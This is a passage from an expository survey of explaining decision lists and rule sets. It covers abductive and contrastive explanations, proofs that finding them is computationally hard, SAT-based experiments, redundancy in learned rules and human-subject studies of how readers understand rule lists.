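This list is longer than it needs to be because Ignatiev and Marques-Silva produced it by copying out every path of a decision tree and adding a default. The same function fits in three lines: "if a and b, then yes; else if c and d, then yes; else no". A learner that penalizes length would favor this shorter version, in which the rule that fires on this case contains exactly the two conditions that matter.

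*No silver bullet* (2023), a later paper by the same two researchers, has a similar example, in which a rule with five conditions fires although two would be enough. That list also reduces to one two-condition rule and a default. These examples therefore count more against badly written lists than against lists in general. But a short list can have a milder form of the same problem. For patient C, rule 1 gives one sufficient reason and leaves out the other.

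### Conditions the printed rule leaves out

The opposite fault is more serious because it makes the explanation false. Patient D shows that "no fever" doesn't guarantee that a patient is routine. A later rule's antecedent guarantees its prediction only if no earlier rule that predicts another class could match first.

*No silver bullet* gives a procedure that anyone can follow by hand:

1. Write down the conditions of the rule that fired.
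2. For each earlier rule that predicts a different class, add one fact about the case that made that rule fail.

For patient A, step 1 gives "no fever". Rule 1, which predicts urgent, did not fire because A doesn't have low blood pressure, so step 2 adds "no low blood pressure". Together, these two conditions are A's abductive explanation.

The procedure also works on the ten-line list for "at least three of six symptoms". The fourth rule, "if c and d, then urgent", classifies a patient with symptoms c, d and e as urgent. The first rule predicts routine if c, d, e and f are all absent. It didn't fire because c is present, and c is already in the fourth rule. The third rule predicts routine if a, b, e and f are all absent, and it didn't fire because e is present. Adding e to c and d gives the correct explanation, which is all three symptoms.

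The result always guarantees the prediction, but it may still contain unnecessary conditions. The paper demonstrates this with a seven-rule list:

1. If a and c, then yes.
2. Else if b, d and f, then no.
3. Else if no a, and c, then yes.
4. Else if d and f, then no.
5. Else if no a and no c, then yes.
6. Else if f, then no.
7. Else yes.

Suppose a case has only b, d and f, and rule 2 fires. Rule 1 failed because a and c were both absent, so the reader can add either absence to the explanation. If the reader adds "no c" to b, d and f, b can be dropped because rule 4 would give the same answer without it, which leaves three values. If the reader adds "no a" instead, all four values are needed, because without b a case that had c would match rule 3. To find the shorter explanation, the reader has to look at rules below the one that fired.

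Tracing a list this way is easy to get wrong. Later in the same example, *No silver bullet* says that the default rule fires for a case with none of the features, but rule 5 does. This mistake is some evidence for the paper's argument.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured how much redundancy the hand procedure leaves in explanations from rule lists learned by CN2, always adding the first condition that had failed. On the worst dataset, about half of the values in an average explanation were unnecessary, and for some individual cases the figure was between 80% and 100%. When the path through a decision tree served as the explanation, about 60% of its conditions were unnecessary on the worst dataset for one tree-learning program, and the figure was higher for another. They conjecture that any fixed procedure that people could follow by hand would leave redundant conditions on some list.

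### Why finding these explanations is hard

A computer can search for shorter explanations, but for rule lists this search is computationally hard. Even the simpler problem of deciding whether any case can receive a given class is hard.

This question is NP-complete. That means a program can quickly check a proposed answer, and a polynomial-time method for finding answers would give one for every other problem in NP. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove it by starting from satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. It asks whether any combination of feature values makes a formula true, where the formula consists of clauses joined by "and", and each clause is an "or" of conditions. The proof goes as follows:

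1. To check a proposed case, run it through the list and look at the class. This is quick, so the problem is in NP.
2. Take any formula of clauses. For each clause, write a rule that matches exactly when the clause is false, and have it predict no. For the clause "a or b or no c", the rule is "if no a, no b and c, then no".
3. Add a default rule that predicts yes.
4. A case reaches the default only if every clause is true. The list therefore predicts yes for some case exactly when some combination of values makes the formula true.

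A polynomial-time method for lists would therefore solve satisfiability in polynomial time. This is possible only if P = NP, which nobody has proved or disproved.

The same question is easy for a decision tree. Once a program has removed any paths that contradict themselves, at least one case can reach each remaining leaf, so the program only needs to look for a leaf with the right class.

This difference carries over to abductive explanations. For a tree, a program can start with all the case's values and try removing each one in turn. After each removal, it deletes the branches that contradict the remaining values. If every leaf still in the tree has the same class, the remaining values guarantee the prediction, so the removed value was unnecessary. Otherwise, the program puts the value back. With 30 features, this takes 30 quick checks.

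The same method would work for lists, but each check asks whether any case with the remaining values could get another class, which is the hard question above. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that finding an abductive explanation stays hard even when no rule has more than three conditions. Their proof uses formulas that join conjunctions of up to three conditions with "or". Deciding whether such a formula is true in every case is hard. They turn each conjunction into a rule that predicts "yes", with "no" as the default, and ask for an explanation of one "yes" case. The explanation is empty if the formula is always true, because the list then always predicts "yes". Otherwise it must contain at least one value. A fast method for finding explanations would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether the formula is always true.

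Despite this theorem, readers of such a list still have a short, correct reason for the prediction. Every rule above the default predicts yes, so the rule that fired guarantees the answer with at most three conditions. The hard part is finding out whether two, one or none would be enough.

A case that reaches the default can need a much longer explanation. Suppose a list has 20 rules, each of which classifies a patient as urgent if a particular symptom is present, and classifies everyone else as routine. Explaining why a patient is routine requires stating that all 20 symptoms are absent. The explanation depends only on the predictions, so it would be just as long for any other type of model that made the same ones.

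Contrastive explanations are also hard to compute. *No silver bullet* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a case's prediction can be changed at all, even when the reader knows which rule fired.

### Limits that make the problem easier

All these results describe how the computation grows as lists get larger. Ordyniak and colleagues identified which limits on a list remove this difficulty. The table summarises their results for finding the explanation with the fewest features. "Easy" means that if the quantity in the first column is small, the running time grows only polynomially with everything else.

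| What is small | Abductive explanation | Contrastive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The number of rules | Easy | Easy |
| The number of conditions per rule | Hard | Hard |
| The size of the explanation | Hard | Polynomial for each fixed size, but the power rises with the size |
| Both conditions per rule and the size of the explanation | Hard | Easy |

The number of rules is therefore the limit that matters most. The result holds for any number of conditions per rule, though the general method behind it is too slow to use directly. Short lists don't need that method. For example, five rules with two conditions each mention at most ten features, and a program can check all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no features almost instantly.

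The last row depends on a simple method, shown here on patient C, who is urgent. The program first picks a rule that predicts another class, which here can only be rule 2, "no fever", so it removes C's fever. Rule 1 comes first and still matches, so the program must also make one of that rule's conditions fail. It tries removing the chest pain and, separately, the low blood pressure, and each attempt gives one of C's contrastive explanations. If rules have at most three conditions and explanations at most three features, the program tries at most 27 combinations of such choices for each target rule.

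Ordyniak and colleagues found no major difference between lists and unordered rule sets on these problems. Both were considerably harder to explain than trees, but finding the abductive explanation with the fewest features is NP-hard for trees too.

### Explaining lists with thousands of rules

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easy on the lists people use. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested this with 72 datasets. They split each dataset into five parts and used CN2 to learn a list from every combination of four, which gave 360 lists. The shortest list had 6 rules, and the longest had 2,055 rules containing 6,754 conditions in total.

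Their program used a SAT solver for the difficult check. The program wrote a formula that was true of any case that had the chosen values but received a different class from the original. If the solver proved that no such case existed, the values guaranteed the prediction. The program also used the connection between abductive and contrastive explanations to find new explanations from those it already had.

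It found every abductive and contrastive explanation for every case in all 72 datasets, on a laptop, within the limit of 30 minutes per list. Some of the formulas had almost four million clauses. Explaining lists like these is therefore much easier in practice than the NP-hardness results might suggest.

The length of the explanations is more troubling for readers. The average abductive explanation had between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the dataset. Explanations at the upper end are too long for most people to keep in mind, even with every unnecessary feature removed. Contrastive explanations were much shorter, averaging at most 2.8 features on any dataset. Most cases had only one abductive explanation but several contrastive ones, so a person who wanted a different outcome could often choose between several changes.

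### The short lists that the experiment left out

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva decided against using newer methods that learn sparse lists, including CORELS, because those methods accept only yes-or-no features and because their lists had "a couple of rules and a few literals in total", which made them uninteresting for the study.

This gives defenders of short lists a good reply. Rudin argued that a list can serve as its own explanation when a person can read it, and 2,055 rules are too many to read. The experiment shows that long lists from a greedy learner need a program to explain them. It didn't test the lists she recommends, and the reason for leaving them out suggests they were too simple to need such a program.

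The list that CORELS found for Broward County, which uses only age, sex and prior offences, shows how well a short list can explain its predictions. Every rule above the default predicts "yes", so each one guarantees its prediction when read alone. All of their conditions are also needed. Explaining a "no" takes slightly more work because the default has no conditions. For a 40-year-old man with one prior offence, his age and record are enough to guarantee a "no".

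For any list of five rules with two conditions each, the hand procedure gives at most six values: two from the fifth rule and one for each of the four before it. The arbitrarily large gap that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva count against a model can appear across a family of increasingly long lists, but not within a list of five short rules.

*Interpretable DNFs* (Cooper, Bousdira and Carbonnel, 2025) reaches a compatible result from a stricter definition. It calls a family of models interpretable only if, for some fixed number k, every decision has an abductive explanation with at most k features. Decision lists in general don't meet this definition, as the list of 20 symptoms suggests. But the paper proves that a family of yes-or-no models meets it exactly when every model in the family can be written as a formula of limited length made of conjunctions joined by "or". Lists with a fixed limit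 on both rules and conditions can be written this way. The paper also shows that if every decision has an explanation with at most k features, then 2kᵏ sets of features are enough to explain all decisions. For k = 3, that is 54 sets, no matter how many features the data has.

However, a long list can still have short explanations. The list for "at least three of six symptoms" has nine rules above its default, but three present symptoms are enough to explain any "urgent" prediction, and four absent ones are enough to explain any "routine" prediction.

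The reply is limited because short lists are often less accurate than other models, and a user who needs a longer list to reduce the errors has the kind of model that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva studied. Even then, they don't advise against rule lists. *No silver bullet* says one reason to use such models is that programs can explain them efficiently and with a logical guarantee.

### Overlap and redundancy in learned rules

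Siala and colleagues proved that if a rule set has two properties, the rule that fired is an abductive explanation, so a reader can quote it without the extra work. The first is no negative overlap, meaning that no possible case matches two rules that predict different classes. The second is that no rule contains a redundant condition.

A condition can be redundant in two ways. It is locally redundant if the rest of the rule already implies it. For example, if only adults have salaries, a rule for people with a salary doesn't need the condition "over 10". It is globally redundant if other rules for the same class already cover the cases it excludes. In "urgent if fever; urgent if chest pain, low blood pressure and no fever", the condition "no fever" is globally redundant because the first rule already classifies every patient with a fever as urgent.

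They then looked for both faults in models learned by widely used programs. In rule sets from Orange, a data-mining toolkit, about 50% of pairs of rules with different predictions overlapped, compared with 99% in those from Boomer. Overlap is less of a concern in Boomer, which adds up the votes of many rules, as SLIPPER does, and relies on overlap for its accuracy. Both figures count every logically possible overlap, even if no case in the data falls into it.

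Decision trees can't have overlapping rules, but they had far more redundant conditions. Of 196 classification trees built with the scikit-learn library, 175 had at least one globally redundant condition, and the analysis of the other 21 ran out of time. On average, about a third of the conditions in those 175 trees were globally redundant. Trees from a program that searches for the optimal tree had less redundancy, with about 10% of conditions redundant in the affected trees.

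If rules with different predictions never match the same case, their order has no effect, so a reader can safely quote any rule above the default by itself, as with a two-class RIPPER list.

Post-hoc explanations in the form of rules can conflict too. Siala and colleagues examined Anchors, a method that explains a black box's individual predictions with "sufficient" rules. Among pairs of these rules with different predictions, between 0.25% and 9.4% overlapped on data about income, loans and reoffending. If a case that fits both rules in a pair can occur, at least one of the rules must be wrong about it.

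### Whether a minimal guarantee is the right standard

Abductive explanations have to hold for every possible combination of the other features, however rare. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) describes a common criticism that this requirement makes them too rigid and often too long to be informative. One alternative requires only that the prediction holds with high probability, such as 90%.

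The printed rule can sometimes meet this standard. In the invented records of 1,000 patients used earlier, 660 had no fever, and the triage list classified 600 of those (91%) as routine. A doctor might accept "if no fever, then routine" as a summary of the list, though it would be dangerously wrong about the other 60 patients.

Adding a true fact to an explanation of this kind can weaken it. Suppose 120 of the patients without fever had chest pain, and 60 of those also had low blood pressure. Adding "chest pain" to patient A's explanation would lower the probability of "routine" from 91% to 50%. A program therefore can't find an explanation by removing one value at a time until no single removal works, because removing two together might work. Bassan and colleagues note that finding even an irreducible explanation of this kind is NP-hard for decision trees.

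Relationships between features cause a different problem. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) considers data in which the features are either all true or all false, so any single feature guarantees the prediction. If chest pain, low blood pressure and fever always occurred together, "fever" would be a sufficient reason for the prediction of a list that tested only for chest pain. But if such relationships are ignored, explanations may include conditions that other features already imply. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) proposes new definitions that take these relationships into account and remove superfluous and redundant explanations.

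An explanation of the class can also leave out information that the rule gives. In the probabilistic version of the triage list, patient C's risk is 80% because rule 1 fires. Fever alone guarantees only a risk of at least 60%. Telling a doctor that C is urgent "because of the fever" would be logically correct, but the doctor wouldn't learn that C is in the highest-risk group.

It is also unclear whether people want the shortest reason. *Automated Explanation Selection for Scientific Discovery* (2024) cites research in which people tended to prefer short explanations that apply to many situations, but also tended to pick out unusual events as causes. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that necessary reasons seem to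 suit people better than sufficient ones, but some predictions have no necessary reasons. Patient C's prediction seems to have none, at least in the everyday sense of "necessary", because no single change would make C routine.

Of the standard's two requirements, guaranteeing the prediction matters more than removing every unnecessary condition. An explanation should guarantee the prediction because otherwise the same reason could apply to someone who was treated differently, as "no fever" applies to both A and D. If a list has five short rules, an extra condition or two will rarely confuse anyone and may show how the list reached its answer. In a list with hundreds of rules, redundant conditions can make the important ones hard to find, and a program should remove them. A hospital that wanted to meet both requirements could display the rule that fired together with any facts needed to rule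 out earlier ones, so that patient A's record would read "routine: no fever, and no low blood pressure".

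## What experiments with readers have found

A doctor who gives "no fever" as the full reason why patient A is routine has misread the triage list. Only experiments can show how often people make such mistakes, and the results depend on the task. Researchers have asked people to predict a model's answer for one case, describe what the model does overall, and find its mistakes. A rule list could suit one of these tasks and not another, since classifying one patient with the triage list takes seconds, but describing every routine patient requires combining rule 2 with the exception above it.

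*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) notes that many proposed forms of explanation, including falling rule lists, have "face-validity", meaning that they look understandable. Looking understandable is weak evidence that people read them correctly.

### Describing a whole model

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested rule lists on 47 students from a data-mining course at Stanford. Each student saw one of two models for diagnosing six diseases, either a rule set from the researchers' own method or a Bayesian rule list.

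Each student answered ten true-or-false questions on whether a few facts about a patient were enough to be "absolutely sure" of a particular disease. Each student also wrote two descriptions of the patients that the model would diagnose with a given disease, and two judges marked each description right or wrong.

| Measure | Rule set | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false answers correct | 97% | 82% |
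| Time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Descriptions correct | 81% | 17% |
| Time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |
| Words per correct description | 31 | 121 |

Students would get half of these questions right by guessing, so the 82% overstates how often they knew the answer. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew the answer 64% of the time with the list and 94% with the set. The times and word counts for descriptions of the list are rough because, judging from the standard errors, they come from only about seven correct descriptions.

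The students did worse with the list even though it had less to read. The list had 11 rules and the set had 12. Lakkaraju and colleagues give an average rule length of 8.5 conditions for the list and 3.2 for the set, but for each rule in the list they also counted the conditions of all the rules above it. If the printed conditions were spread evenly across the list, it had about 1.4 per rule, or 16 in total, compared with 38 in the set.

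The order of the rules is a more likely cause, and the students' mistakes support this. They often forgot that a rule applies only when none of the earlier ones do. They tended to describe both models as a simple collection of conditions, which is accurate only for the set.

Still, besides differing in order, the two models came from different algorithms and made different predictions. The list had no rules for two rare cancers, and it probably moved back and forth between diseases. In an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues, the second, fourth and sixth rules all predict depression. A correct description of depression needs one exception for the second rule, two for the fourth and three for the sixth. RIPPER would have kept the rules for depression together. In the Broward County list, every rule above the default predicts "yes", so a description of the "yes" cases needs no exceptions.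 The 17% figure may not apply to lists that keep rules with the same prediction together.

The marking may also have favoured the set. In the printed example of a set, one rule predicts lung cancer for smokers aged 50 or over with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers aged 60 or over whose body mass index is above a cutoff. A 65-year-old smoker could match both, and the printed rules don't show which prediction applies, so strictly nobody could be "absolutely sure" of lung cancer from the first rule alone. The marking guidelines for descriptions cover the rules and the words that connect them, but not tie-breaks.

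A cleaner experiment would compare one list with a rule set that makes exactly the same predictions, showing each version to half of the readers. The triage list, for example, can be rewritten as such a set. Readers would also classify complete cases, the task that suits a list best, which Lakkaraju and colleagues didn't include.

### Predicting the answer for one case

*An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans and colleagues, 2011) compared three ways of presenting a model. A decision table is a grid that pairs each combination of conditions with a prediction. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with trees or rules.

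*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) reports that in an experiment by Huysmans and colleagues, people who used larger models answered more slowly, less accurately and less confidently, although the pattern was weaker in some parts. Huysmans and colleagues concluded that beyond a certain size a model stops being useful in practice.

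Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, tried to find out which kinds of complexity slow people down. They wrote rule sets by hand about imaginary aliens, so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. Some of the sets matched medicines to symptoms and others matched foods to situations. Participants did three tasks:

- choose a medicine or food that fits the rules;
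- check whether a suggested one fits;
- decide whether the answer to that check would change if one fact about the alien were different.

The researchers recruited 900 people online and kept 367. Almost all the others failed the practice questions, so the results come from people who were already fairly good at following logical rules.

The table gives the average extra time for each added piece of complexity. A "recurring combination" is a group of conditions that can appear in several rules, such as "low blood pressure and confused".

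| Addition | Medicines | Foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.2 seconds | 1.0 seconds |
| One more item in the "then" part of the rules | 2.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| One more recurring combination | 6.0 seconds | 5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of a relevant feature | 1.9 seconds | 0.9 seconds |

After a correction for the large number of tests, only recurring combinations had a statistically significant effect in both settings. Extra rules had a significant effect in only one setting, though the paper's text and its results table are inconsistent about which. Repeated features had no significant effect in either setting.

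Lage and colleagues found that people took 8 to 13 seconds longer when each combination of conditions had its own name and a separate definition than when the conditions were written out in every rule. They had expected the names to help, as when a list defines "shock" once and then uses the word. The names were new to the participants, so a doctor might still find a familiar term helpful.

None of these additions had a clear effect on accuracy. That may be because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed, so people who found a question difficult took longer over it. Going from two rules to ten added only eight or nine seconds.

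The type of question made more difference. In the experiments on model size, the odds of a correct answer were about four to five times lower when people had to consider a changed fact than when they had to choose a medicine or food. Someone who chose correctly 90% of the time would correctly answer between 62% and 69% of the questions about changed facts. Defendants who want to know what would have changed the prediction about them are asking this harder kind of question.

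These rules were unordered, and it isn't clear how the times would carry over to a list. Someone classifying a case with a list can stop at the first rule that matches, which saves time. But if a fact about the case changes, an earlier rule can match, so the reader has to start again from the top. For example, if patient A's blood pressure were low, rule 1 would match before the reader reached the rule that originally classified A.

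Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2007), in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, tested lists that RIPPER had learned. Their data were 122 emails that an employee of the energy company Enron had sorted into four folders. The participants were 13 students without a computer science background. They saw three kinds of explanation for the folder that a program had chosen:

- the RIPPER rule that fired, with the other rules printed below it;
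- the words that had most influenced a different program, one that gives each word a weight for each folder;
- an earlier email that this second program treated as similar.

The students then predicted where each system would put a new email. Nearly all were right with the rules and with the influential words, but only four of the 13 were right with the similar emails. When the researchers asked why an email had gone to a certain folder, most students could answer with a rule, and some came close to the actual one.

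Nine of the 13 students ranked the rules as the easiest explanation to understand, and seven liked them best overall. One student who liked the similar emails contrasted them with "a bunch of rules with no reason behind it". These results suggest that people without technical training can follow a RIPPER list, but the sample is too small to show how often they would misread one.

### Finding mistakes

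The same students also had to move misfiled emails to the right folder. They disagreed with the program on 28% of the emails. Judged by the owner's filing, they were right on 22% and wrong on 6%. On another 22%, neither the student nor the program chose the owner's folder, so the students corrected only about half of the program's mistakes.

These figures combine all three kinds of explanation, and accuracy after the corrections was 71% to 72% for each. Every group received explanations, so the experiment can't show whether reading a rule helped anyone find an error. Some errors were probably impossible to catch without knowing what the owner knew.

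Some students given the rules worked through fewer emails when the predictions they saw were more accurate. Stumpf and colleagues suggest that a flaw may be harder to spot when the system is usually right. If this holds more widely, a good list would be harder to check than a poor one, but the result is only suggestive and comes from a small group.

The students were better at suggesting improvements. Across the three kinds of explanation they made 331 suggestions, more than half of them about which words to use. One student proposed a rule that would file an email as company news if it contained "changes" and "policy". Stumpf and colleagues estimated that learning programs could use about half of the suggestions without major changes. They didn't retrain the programs in this experiment, so it only partly supports Rudin's argument that people can improve a model they can read.

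More explanation doesn't always help people notice errors. Lage and colleagues summarise a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, in which very detailed explanations made users trust the system more but also rely on it too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented the over-reliance but lowered trust. A hospital that wants doctors to question a rule list may therefore have to accept that they will trust it less.

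### Whether people find short rules convincing

People can apply a rule correctly without believing it. Fürnkranz and colleagues call a model comprehensible if people make few mistakes when applying it, and plausible if people are likely to accept it as an explanation. Rule-learning programs usually favour short rules, and the researchers wanted to know whether readers do too.

In five experiments, 390 people made almost 3,000 judgments about pairs of rules. Each pair had a short rule and a long one that gave the same kind of prediction and usually covered a similar number of cases. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, and the other if it had broad gills, a smooth stalk above the ring, a single ring and brown spores. Participants said which rule was more plausible and how strongly they felt.

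The table shows the results of the first experiment. The correlation can range from −1 to 1, and a positive number means people tended to favour the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Pairs | Judgments | Correlation between length and plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 80 | 408 | 0.05 |
| Quality of life in cities | 36 | 184 | 0.20 |
| Film ratings | 32 | 160 | −0.01 |
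| Poisonous mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 |

Only the results for cities and mushrooms differed significantly from zero, and in both cases people favoured the longer rules.

Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. In the original experiment, people read about Linda, a bright, outspoken woman who had campaigned on social issues as a student. 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by resemblance, and the longer description sounds more like Linda. A rule with four conditions may likewise sound more like a real mushroom than a rule with one.

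Another possible cause is the ambiguity of the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one or the other. A reader who understands a rule this way would apply "chest pain and low blood pressure" to patients with only one of the two, and would think that adding conditions makes a rule broader.

To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment and added entry questions that people could answer only if they read "and" as "both". The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for the rules about cities and from 13% to 44% for the rules about mushrooms. Among those who passed, the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (−0.03) and fell to 0.28 for mushrooms.

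The rise in failures suggests that when a rule list is given to the public, a sizeable minority may misread even a single rule, before the order of the rules adds any difficulty. But some people may have failed because the new questions also required them to notice that two conditions could never both be true.

In a further experiment, participants also saw how many films each rule matched and how often it was right. One rule predicted a bad rating for English-language films and was right for 52% of 995 films. Another predicted a bad rating for English-language films released in 2010 and was right for 53% of 55. The difference between 52% and 53% means very little, because the margin of error is about 3 percentage points for the first rule and 13 for the second. Yet participants favoured rules with a higher percentage (a correlation of 0.24), and the number of films had no measurable effect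 on their choices. Readers of a probabilistic rule list could make the same mistake with a rule based on a few dozen patients, unless the list also shows the uncertainty, as the Bayesian stroke list does.

Fürnkranz and colleagues discuss two more influences on plausibility. People may favour a rule because they recognise the things it mentions, and adding a condition that only weakly supports the conclusion may make a rule less convincing.

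Readers' familiarity with the subject seems to affect whether they find larger or smaller models easier to understand. In 2011, Allahyari and Lavesson asked 100 students to compare trees and rules from several programs, including JRip. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was employment contracts, which they were likely to know about, and smaller models easier when it was fitting contact lenses.

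Medical experts have objected to short rules too. Kononenko reported in 1993 that doctors rejected rules from a decision tree because they were too short, and preferred a method that showed how the evidence from every feature counted for or against a conclusion. In later work by Gamberger and Lavrač, medical experts found rules more plausible when other typical features of the patients were listed beside them. For the triage list, a doctor might see "if chest pain and low blood pressure, then urgent", with a note that these patients are often also pale and sweating, though the rule doesn't require those signs.

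These findings don't show that longer rules are better. Participants in the experiments by Fürnkranz and colleagues judged single rules on subjects where they had no special knowledge, and some liked longer rules because of a mistake in reasoning. Doctors may have a better reason for wanting more detail, since they can't tell from a short rule whether the model took something important into account.

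### Scores in place of readers

Experiments with people take time, so most papers that call a rule list interpretable rely on counts instead. Proença and van Leeuwen, for example, call their four-rule list for classifying animals "very easy to interpret" and compare methods by the size of the lists they produce.

Lakkaraju and colleagues calculated five scores for each model: the number of rules, the average number of conditions, how much the rules overlap, how many cases no rule covers, and how many classes have at least one rule. They set the overlap score to zero for every rule list, since only one rule fires on each case. A list therefore gets a perfect overlap score, even though the students who read the list in their experiment made more mistakes.

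Haddouchi and Berrado (2024), in *Forest-ORE*, use similar measures to extract a small set of rules from a random forest. By default, they let at most three rules apply to any case. They cite the Stanford experiment as evidence that people reason more accurately about sets than about lists. But they think an ordered list may suit tasks such as diagnosis, where people already reason step by step.

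Lage and colleagues found that repeating features had little effect on their participants, so they question the emphasis on overlap and suggest that researchers concentrate on a model's length and how it introduces new concepts. But their experiment doesn't show that readers can cope with rules that contradict each other, because repeated features are not the same as overlapping rules. "If fever" and "if chest pain" share no feature, yet both match a patient with both symptoms. "If age under 50" and "if age at least 60" share a feature but never match the same person.

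The usual counts, of rules and of conditions, can also conflict. Fürnkranz and colleagues give two rule lists for recognising poisonous mushrooms. The first begins "if it smells foul, then poisonous", which is right for all 2,160 mushrooms it matches, and most of its rules have one condition. The second begins with a five-condition rule that is right for all 2,192 mushrooms it matches. The second list has fewer rules, but they are much longer. A score for comparing the lists needs a weight for each extra rule and another for each extra condition. The times that Lage and colleagues measured can't be used to set the weight for conditions, because their experiment varied the length of the "then" part and not the number of conditions in the "if" part.

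Krishnan and Hougen proposed two scores in 2026. One, the Rule Understandability Score, combines the stability of the rules, the compactness of the model and the complexity of the rules. It leaves out accuracy so that good predictions can't make up for poor readability. The other score adds accuracy to the same three components.

Keeping accuracy separate is sensible, but a program can calculate the whole understandability score without anyone reading the rules. The stability component is especially far from what a reader experiences. People have more reason to draw conclusions from rules that a method finds every time, but stability doesn't make the rules easier to follow. A list could be identical in every run and still mislead anyone who quotes its third rule without the first two.

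Other researchers base size limits on psychology. Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, cite findings that people can handle only about four or five interacting variables at once, fewer than Rudin's limit of about seven. These limits concern what people can hold in mind, but readers don't have to memorise a printed list. In experiments by Lage and colleagues, participants were not clearly less accurate with ten rules than with two. A limit of five or seven is therefore a cautious guess for a printed list, though it may fit better when someone has to remember the rules or describe them all.

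### Claims these experiments did not test

The claim that a list of three to five rules explains itself still rests largely on how short the list is. The Stanford students had a longer list, with 11 rules for a problem with six diseases. None of these experiments gave judges or defendants a list like the one for Broward County and asked them to explain a prediction.

These experiments also did not test Wang and Rudin's expectation that falling rule lists would help doctors. An experiment could do so by comparing how often doctors underestimate the same patients' risk with a falling list and with an ordinary probabilistic one.

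The repaired explanation for patient A, "no fever, and no low blood pressure", would be just as easy to test. Half of the readers would see this version and half would see only the printed condition, "no fever". Both groups would predict what the list does with patient D, who has chest pain and low blood pressure but no fever. If the longer explanation works, fewer of the readers who see it should predict that the list sends patient D to the waiting room.
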